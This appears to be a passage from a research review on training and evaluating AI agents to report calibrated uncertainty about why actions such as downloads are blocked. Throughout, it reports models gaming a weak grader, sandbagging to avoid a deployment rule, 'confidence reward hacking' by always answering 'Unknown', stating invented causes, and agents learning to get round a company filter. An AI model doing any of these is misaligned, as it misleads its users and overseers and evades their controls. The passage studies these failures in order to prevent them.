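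In *repeated sampling*, the experimenter puts the same question to the model many times and counts how often it gives each answer, without asking it for numbers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared this method with stated confidence and with the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, using questions about whether one thing directly causes another. On average, agreement between samples had a lower calibration error and Brier score than either alternative.

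This method can seriously overstate an agent's confidence about hidden causes. If an agent correctly believes there is a 60% chance of a filter and is asked twenty times for the most likely cause, it should answer "the filter" every time. Counting those answers would put its confidence at 100% and its expected Brier score at 0.80, although its beliefs are right. The paper cautions against reading agreement as a calibrated probability of being correct. Sampling is more useful for averaging stated probabilities over several attempts, which smooths out the inconsistency that ARGUS's developers saw.

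Ordinary words are hard to score because readers disagree about how likely "probably" is. The experimenter could fix a scale in the prompt, for example by defining "probably" as 60% to 80%, but then the test wouldn't show how the agent normally uses these words. Another option is to show the agent's message to people who don't know the true cause, ask them how likely they think each possible cause is, and score their average answer with the Brier rule. This measures what a user would conclude from the message. Readers bring their own expectations about firewalls, so a second group should answer the same question after seeing only the 403 error. The difference between the two groups' scores measures the effect of the agent's message.

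### Scoring the message to the user

Panels of readers are slow and expensive, so most studies have a language model judge free text against a checklist. What the score means depends on the questions in the checklist. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults injected into live cloud software, uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis identifies the injected fault and whether it avoids blaming healthy components. These questions suit a task where a good investigator can find the answer. In the masked-cause experiment, the explanation "your company's firewall blocked the download" would pass them in 60% of runs and fail in the rest, though the agent had the same evidence every time.

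The judge should therefore see what the agent saw, but not the true cause. It can list each cause the agent mentions in its message and record how strongly the agent asserts it. The experimenter already knows how strong each assertion should be.

| Wording in the message | Correct probability (%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The company's filter blocked the download." | 60 | Overstated |
| "The company's filter probably blocked the download." | 60 | Fair |
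| "The access key may have expired." | 30 | Fair |
| "The access key has probably expired." | 30 | Overstated |
| "This isn't a problem with your access key." | 30 | Overstated, because it rules out a live possibility |

Bi, Wang and Ma's checklist includes a question on whether an answer presents as established what the evidence only suggests. Checking for this revealed far more faults than a test of accuracy would have. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated its evidence in 91%, and only 9% of its answers were both correct and not overstated. In one case, the official finding on a failed take-off was a loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model declared an engine failure, based on an unsupervised test that had found one weak cylinder.

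When an answer leaves the cause open, the judge also checks whether it names specific missing evidence and whether that evidence is absent from the file. Both checks also suit blocked actions. "I can't determine the cause" is honest after a 403 error with no explanation, but "I can't tell without the proxy's log" is more useful to the person who has to fix the problem.

### How far to trust the judge

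Judge models also make mistakes. Sethi and colleagues found that their judge sometimes labelled truthful refusals as false on the 336 test questions that fell outside the tool's purpose. A human annotator checked ten of these labels and found all ten wrong. Ten is a small number (if a quarter of such labels were right, ten checked labels would still all be wrong about 6% of the time), but the researchers left all 336 questions out of their main analysis because of this result.

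The judge had difficulty with claims about a tool's scope, such as "this tool doesn't cover that." Whether such a claim is an excuse or a fact depends on the tool's description, and a judge without the description can only guess. Blocked downloads would raise the same problem. If the system prompt mentions that the company filters its traffic, an agent that suspects the filter has evidence for its suspicion, but a judge that saw only the 403 would mark the suspicion as baseless. Sethi and colleagues suspect that other studies of refusals have the same flaw.

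Errors like this matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 messages contain an invented cause, and that the judge catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the other 990. It then flags about 60 messages, about 50 of them wrongly. Singh and Sethi and colleagues measured rates of invented policy reasons that were mostly below 2%, so anyone repeating such work should have people check every flagged message and a sample of the others.

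Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with those of a person or a second judge. Raw agreement can be misleading here. If two judges each flagged 2% of messages at random, they would agree on about 96% of messages, nearly all of them ones that neither had flagged. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
        / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
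```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two random judges get a kappa of 0 even though they agree 96% of the time.

Kaynar and colleagues used kappa to choose what to measure. On a sample of 216 runs, two judge models sorted each agent's behaviour into categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The judges agreed on 67% of runs, for a kappa of 0.58; chance alone would have produced agreement on about a fifth. When the same judges compared each final answer with the known truth and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%, for a kappa of 0.91. The researchers therefore dropped the behaviour categories and reported only outcomes.

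Judging whether an agent invented a cause falls somewhere between those two. It takes more interpretation than checking a revenue total against the right figure, but less than applying a category like "drift", because the judge can use the table of wordings above. A pilot study would have to measure the kappa.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two judges can make the same mistakes. Sethi and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.89 with a human on questions within the tool's scope, but the whole check covered 30 items and one annotator, and both the judge and the main model under test came from Google's Gemini family. They tried a judge from outside that family but dropped it because it never used the label for false refusals. Bi, Wang and Ma had a related problem, since GPT-6 Sol was their main judge and had also written the training examples. They repeated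 the judging with Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7, which is a sensible precaution when a judge may score text like its own too highly.

### Confidence that the task will succeed

Research on calibrated agents usually doesn't measure confidence about causes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), for example, estimates the probability that an agent's whole run will succeed. The method summarizes the probabilities that the model assigned to each word it generated as 48 features, such as how confidence changed from one step to the next. A simple statistical model then computes the estimate from these features. The agent states its own confidence only in one of the paper's baselines.

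On eight sets of questions and tasks, the method was generally much better calibrated than that baseline. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656, and the version of the method with all 48 features reduced this to 0.072. But the method was barely better at telling successful runs from failed ones. Given one of each, it ranked the successful run higher 61.7% of the time, compared with 61.4% for stated confidence. The improvement in calibration on this test came almost entirely from learning that the agent usually fails, which is the base-rate problem again. On two other sets, the method ranked runs noticeably better than stated confidence did.

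A score of this type is of little use after a refused download. The agent already knows that the download failed, so a well-calibrated estimate of success would be close to zero, whatever the cause and whatever the agent told its user. Someone could retrain the method to predict whether the cause an agent names is the true one. In the masked runs, it would learn to assign a 60% probability whenever the agent blamed the filter, and it could do no better, because nothing in the agent's run depends on the true cause.

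### Calibrated diagnosis of cloud incidents

Engineers who run large cloud services have a more similar problem. When a service fails, they look for the *root cause*, the fault that set off the others, and must decide how far to trust a program's suggestion. *LM-PACE* (2024) used similar past incidents to give a separate confidence score to each root cause that a model proposed. On more than 100,000 incidents at Microsoft, its calibration error was 31% of the error from simply asking the model. Each score covers only the proposed cause, so an engineer who doubts that cause learns nothing about the alternatives.

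More recent systems tend to replace the number with a decision about whether to name a cause. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses network failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its predecessors added up weighted warning signs and named the component with the highest total as the cause. In a network as large as Azure's, some components always show minor faults, so the older systems named one even when the network wasn't responsible, and 18% to 22% of their diagnoses were false.

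CoreSec instead treats each source of evidence as required, sufficient or merely supporting, and abstains if the evidence is missing or contradictory. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, its rate of false accusations fell below 1%, and its abstentions fell from 10% at first to 1.5% in the latest six months. These figures come from daily use on a network with many sensors, where the evidence usually identifies the fault. After a bare 403, a system with CoreSec's rules would have to abstain every time, so it would never tell the user that the filter was twice as likely as the key to be the cause.

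*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a system that can leave cases open. Several expert models collect evidence for and against competing explanations, and a coordinating model marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence. On 66 real incidents, judges scored the system's final answers at 57.7, compared with 51.0 for a similar system without this record of evidence. It completed 62 cases and the similar system completed 65, a difference the paper attributes to "more calibrated non-closure". "Calibrated" has a looser meaning there than in this report. The system ranks explanations by counting assessments for and against each one, and the paper states that this score isn't meant as a calibrated probability.

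No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test the probabilities that a system assigns to competing causes of a cloud incident. One obstacle is the lack of reliable answers to score against. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system for large-scale infrastructure, points out that reports written after an incident mix what engineers knew at the time with what they learned later, and that some incidents are never traced to a definite cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such reports from five cloud providers, so a fair test of confidence on it would first have to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

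Bi, Wang and Ma had the same problem with 319 server incidents that had no official report. They used GPT-6 Sol to judge which of these had enough evidence to name a cause, after showing it another system's conclusions. The same model then investigated the test cases under the ordinary rules and named a cause in only 5 of the 39 it had marked as solvable. The researchers excluded these incidents from their main results.

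Injected faults avoid the problem because the experimenter knows the cause from the start. SREGym already injects faults into working systems and records what they were. To turn it into a masked-cause experiment, someone would have to fix the rate of each fault, stop the agent from inspecting the system after the first error, and ask the agent for probabilities as well as a diagnosis.

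## How could models be trained to report calibrated uncertainty about causes?

An agent's explanation of a refused download depends partly on which answers its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the masked-cause experiment, the filter causes 60% of refusals, an expired key 30% and the data site 10%. If the grader gives 1 point for naming the true cause and 0 for anything else, an agent that always blames the filter averages 0.6 points, while one that admits it doesn't know gets 0. Adding "probably" earns no extra points, so training doesn't encourage it.

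### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the general argument that common benchmarks reward language models for guessing when they are uncertain. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both mistakes and "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10 but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The paper therefore argues that separate honesty tests are unlikely to help much while the main benchmarks penalise admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

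The 2025 paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the agent's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

```
Guessing:      p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
Not guessing:  0

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.75:  0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6
```

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, blaming the filter would add 0.2 points on average, so the agent should name the filter as the cause.

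This penalty would stop the agent from blaming the filter too readily, but it would also hide how likely the agent considers each cause. At a threshold of 0.75, the agent answers "I don't know" whether the filter's probability is 60% or 10%, so its user never learns that the filter is twice as likely as the key. Rewarding the agent based on the probability it states would preserve that information.

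### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask a model for an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to:

```
p² − (q − p)²
```

The first term is largest when the agent names the most probable cause, and the second is zero when it states its true confidence. The agent therefore does best by naming the filter as the cause and reporting 60% confidence.

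| Answer after the refused download | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| The filter, 60% confident | 0.36 |
| The filter, 100% confident | 0.20 |
| An expired key, 30% confident | 0.09 |
| "Unknown", 0% confident | 0 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging the threshold penalty scheme over many values of t produces rewards of the same kind as Damani and colleagues' reward. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) produces exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

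They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model often lacked evidence, as an agent does after a 403 error with no explanation. They compared their reward with an ordinary one that scored only correctness, and tested the models on six other sets of questions.

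| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Other questions, accuracy (%) | Other questions, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, reducing its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained with the new reward still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. On those questions, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%, which would be a serious fault in an agent that has to divide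 its confidence among a filter, a key and a remote server as possible causes.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar reward to agents on longer tasks. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. On live household tasks in ALFWorld, the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

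GRPO, a standard training algorithm, can make models overconfident even with such a reward. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Bereket and Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division causes the overconfidence when outcomes are partly random, as hidden causes are.

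A group of two answers about the same hidden cause shows why. One puts the probability that the filter is to blame at 60%, the other at 80%. The 80% answer's squared error is 0.12 smaller when the filter is to blame and 0.28 larger when it isn't. If the filter is to blame 60% of the time, the 60% answer does better on average, because 0.4 × 0.28 is more than 0.6 × 0.12. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size. The 80% answer then does better on average, because it has the smaller error 60% of the time.

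In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, predictions stayed calibrated when training didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events with several possible outcomes, also leaves out this division. Its analysis shows that the division can sharpen the probabilities, flatten them or shift them from one outcome to another, so it could also distort the probabilities an agent assigns to a list of possible causes.

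This type of training also has to start from confidence levels the model already uses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm learns only from the values the model produces. If an agent says "95%" after every refusal, the algorithm can't reinforce an answer of "60%".

### Search tools and code tools

Agents that gather evidence have an extra source of overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compared Qwen2.5-3B in three set-ups: without tools, prompted to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three.

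| Questions and tool | No tool (%) | Prompted to use tool (%) | Trained to use tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 88 | 90 | 95 |
| HotpotQA, with search | 86 | 91 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, with code | 97 | 92 | 87 |
| MATH-500, with code | 97 | 91 | 89 |

The paper attributes the search agents' greater overconfidence to a lack of feedback as well as noisy search results. Faulty code often stops with an error, but a search usually returns something, and the agent may treat the search itself as enough checking. This explanation is plausible, but the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject may account for part of the difference. The code-using agents were still badly overconfident, with confidence of 87% or more in their wrong answers.

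The researchers first tried to correct the overconfidence by using Damani and colleagues' reward on search agents. The reward worked badly for the smallest model, as these results on Natural Questions show.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1 | 0.528 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 22.3 | 0.091 |
| The same, with a third of the penalty | 44.5 | 0.307 |
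| Margin-separated | 45.5 | 0.303 |

Under the plain reward, a correct answer with zero confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both earn 0. The *margin-separated* reward puts a gap between them:

```
Correct answer:  1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
Wrong answer:    −β₂ × q²
```

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, an honest answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p² instead of p². On a question where the agent has a 10% chance of being right, trying earns 0.11 instead of 0.01, and giving up earns 0 either way. A gain of 0.01 may be too small to distinguish from noise during training, which would explain why accuracy collapsed even though Damani and colleagues had proved that honest effort earns the most. Accuracy didn't collapse in every case, since a 7B model trained with the plain reward improved from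 61.1% to 65.2% on Natural Questions, but it fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on questions unlike its training data.

The margin-separated reward favours reporting the true probability only if β₁ equals β₂. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that was 60% sure the filter was the cause would do best to report 43%. The remaining calibration error of 0.303 is also high. It equals the trained model's Brier score, which would happen if the model mostly stated confidences near 0% or 100%. An agent that said 60% and was right 60% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.24 and no calibration error. Confidences near 0% or 100% would be of little use when no available evidence can settle the cause. The tests also covered only models with three to seven billion parameters, on questions with short answers.

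### Does post-training destroy calibration that was already there?

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. *Post-training* is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning and training on human ratings. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* argues that base models are often well calibrated and that post-training damages that calibration, so developers "just need to stop destroying it". It suggests, among other things, merging a post-trained model with its base model, which would be much simpler than building new training environments.

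The main evidence comes from GPT-4, whose base model gave probabilities to multiple-choice options A to D that closely matched how often each was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a theoretical reason for the base model's calibration. Training on text prediction penalises wrong probabilities, so if a model could lower its penalty just by scaling some of them up or down, training would tend to make that change. Tan and colleagues compared how different rewards bias stated confidence, and found that rewarding correctness alone left models the most overconfident.

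Damani and colleagues' results complicate this account. Their base model was already poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.53 in its stated confidence on HotpotQA. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the error to 0.37, though probably because the model answered more questions correctly rather than because it judged its own certainty better. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence would have the same error. On unfamiliar questions, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

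These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The GPT-4 result concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, while Damani and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes models that can correctly state how biased a coin is but don't produce heads and tails in matching proportions.

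Calibrated word probabilities alone wouldn't give users honest reports. After a bare 403 error, a perfectly calibrated text predictor might write "your company's filter blocked this" in 60% of its replies, "your key has expired" in 30%, and "the site refused you" in 10%. Each user would see one cause stated as fact, and 54% of those statements would be wrong. Preserving the base model's calibration is worth doing, but the agent still has to learn to express doubt.

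### A training programme for hidden causes

Researchers do not appear to have published any work on training agents to give probabilities for the hidden causes of blocked actions, but they have tried most of the techniques this would require on other problems.

| Ingredient | Already tried | Only proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Questions with relevant paragraphs removed (Damani and colleagues) | Simulated networks with masked causes |
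| Supervised examples | 500 written analyses of uncertainty (Damani and colleagues) | Model reports on refused actions |
| Failure flag | An instruction in the prompt (Sethi and colleagues) | A reward for the correct flag during training |
| Calibration reward | Confidence in an answer, or in the success of a task (Hathidara) | Probabilities for every possible cause |
| Separate self-report | Admissions of broken instructions (OpenAI) | A list of the evidence behind each stated cause |

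The training environments could be much more varied versions of the masked-cause experiment, each with its own network, tools, tasks and failure rates. Some refusals would include the cause, some would include clues, and others would be a bare 403. The environments should also include working tools, so that the agent doesn't learn to expect failure. As in that experiment, the grader can score the agent's probabilities against the correct posterior.

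Before reinforcement learning, developers could train the agent on examples of honest reports, including confident ones for cases where the refusal message includes the cause. The agent would then already give some intermediate probabilities, which reinforcement learning could build on. However, this training could reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 500 analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this reduced calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also reduced accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the examples made the model forget other skills. Mixing the examples with ordinary tasks might prevent this, though they didn't test it.

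The failure flag is easy to grade because the environment records whether each tool returned a usable result. Rewarding correct flags could make models less reliant on developers remembering to prompt for them. The reward must also penalise flagging tools that worked.

### Confessions as a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from other goals. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the original answer.

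In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to admit would be higher. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model can point to what it did wrong and a grader can quickly check it. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of set lengths for a grader that was poor at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Although the same grader scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation.

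Invented causes seem well suited to this method. If an agent confesses, "I blamed the firewall, but no tool output mentioned one," a grader can check this in seconds. But OpenAI's missed confessions mostly came from genuine confusion. An agent that believes a 403 proves there is a firewall has nothing to confess, and its report of no fault is as hard to check as its original message. Asking the agent to quote its evidence for each cause, instead of asking whether it was honest, might expose some of these mistakes.

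Barak and colleagues also found a weakness when they tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. An agent could similarly report that a download was refused without explaining why.

A confession also comes after the answer, so it doesn't help a user who has already read the false cause. Software could request the confession before showing the answer and withhold any answer whose stated cause has no evidence, but this is only a proposal.

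### Answering "unknown" every time

Careless training could teach an agent to avoid inventing causes by never naming one. Tan and colleagues found that, under some rewards, Qwen2.5-3B began to give up in this way, answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This earns a perfect calibration score because that answer is certain to be wrong.

They call this *confidence reward hacking*. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. Adding a reward for correctness helped only if the calibration penalty was small enough. On the hardest questions in their modified HotpotQA set, accuracy was 21.0% with a correctness reward and 20.3% with Damani and colleagues' reward, but 9.6% when they doubled the penalty and 2.0% when they used a logarithmic penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, if an agent names the filter and honestly reports 60% confidence,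 its expected reward is about −0.07. It would do better to name a cause it knows is false and report 0% confidence.

The obvious countermeasure is a reward that always favors honest effort, and Tan and colleagues provide a mathematical test for this. However, a reward can pass the test and still work poorly. One of their more cautious rewards passed, but accuracy on easy problems in one mathematics set fell to 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness reward. Damani and colleagues' reward also passes, but it failed with the small search agent.

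Asking for a probability for every listed cause removes the loophole more directly. A model can exploit the reward only if it can make its own answer wrong, and an agent can't change why its download failed. If it put 100% on "something else" when the real cause was always on the list, it would get the worst possible Brier score. Hathidara's training on recorded attempts, where the outcomes were already fixed, supports this indirectly. Six different rewards, including a logarithmic one, all produced confidence that ranked successes above failures about equally well, though this doesn't show whether the confidence values were accurate.

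To keep a model from telling users it doesn't know the cause when the cause was stated, training should include many refusals with a stated cause, and the grader should count "I don't know" as a mistake in those cases. No experiment has shown what share of the training data these cases must make up.

### Repeating the training set's base rates

An agent can be well calibrated in training by always reporting the base rate of each cause. If a filter caused 60% of refusals in training, the agent might still give the filter a 60% probability at a firm that has no filter.

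Hathidara's results show that a calibration reward can easily teach an agent something other than judgement. Given one step from a successful recorded attempt and one from a failed attempt, the trained agent was more confident in the successful one 68% of the time in ALFWorld. A predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the amount of text the agent had written picked the successful one 79% of the time. This predictor also beat the agent in TextWorld, a set of text adventures, but not in WebShop, an online shopping simulation. In live tests, the trained agents had mostly learned to recognise which tasks they would fail, and were much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

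Developers can counter this by drawing new rates for each simulated network and giving the agent evidence about them, such as a record of earlier refusals. No single answer would then score well on every network. Developers should also keep some networks, tools and causes out of training and use them for testing.

Some evidence suggests that calibration carries over to new material. The margin-separated reward cut the small search agent's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.192 on questions unlike its training data. Damani and colleagues reported a similar drop, from 0.46 to 0.21, on unfamiliar questions. The models remained far from calibrated in both cases, and neither experiment tested whether a model would revise its expectations when the rates of different causes changed.

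### Good numbers above misleading prose

If training rewards only the probabilities an agent reports, its message to the user can still be misleading. An agent could write "filter: 60%" in a field for the grader and tell the user "Your company's firewall blocked this site." Similarly, Sethi and colleagues saw models write a correct FAILED status line and then give a false reason. OpenAI's work on confessions also shows that a model can learn to be truthful in its confession while its main answer remains deceptive.

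The grader should therefore score the message as well. Damani and colleagues describe earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who rewarded a speaker model according to how confident a listener model judged it to be. For blocked actions, a listener model could estimate the probability of each cause from the message alone, as the human readers did in the masked-cause experiment. The closer these estimates were to the correct posterior, the more reward the agent would receive. If the message flatly blamed the firewall, the listener's estimate for that cause would move towards 100%, which would reduce the agent's reward whatever number it had written elsewhere.

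This is only a proposal for hidden causes, and it gives agents something new to exploit. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the weak grader scored the main answers higher and higher while their true accuracy fell. An agent might likewise find phrases that a listener model reads as doubtful but people read as certain. Developers could change the listener periodically and have people read a sample of the messages, especially those with the highest rewards.

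### Giving up on tasks that can be done

If honest failure reports earn rewards, an agent may stop at the first error, even one that a single retry would fix. *The Confidence Dichotomy* includes a cautionary result for MASH, a related method that encourages agents to abstain by penalising excessive searching. MASH lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 45.7% to 36.3%, although two other models did better with it, one slightly and one clearly.

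Calibration training doesn't have to cause this, since the success rate of the agents in Hathidara's study didn't change. But those agents had to estimate their chances while continuing the task, and they got no extra reward for stopping.

Choosing the size and timing of rewards carefully should help. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing the task and 0.3 for honestly reporting failure. If a retry has a 20% chance of working and the agent can still earn the 0.3 afterwards, retrying has an expected value of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 points, which is better than stopping at once. Deducting 0.2 points per retry would lower that to 0.24, less than the 0.3 for stopping, so the agent would learn to stop. Training should therefore include many temporary faults and deduct little for reasonable retries.

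A large reward for completion could also teach an agent to get round the filter. The environment should give no credit for a file the agent obtained by a forbidden route, even if the row count is right. To check whether the agent has become less persistent, developers can compare its success rate on tasks with a permitted solution before and after training. They should report this rate separately for temporary faults and real restrictions, because a single average could hide a decline in handling temporary faults if the agent had also become better at getting round restrictions.
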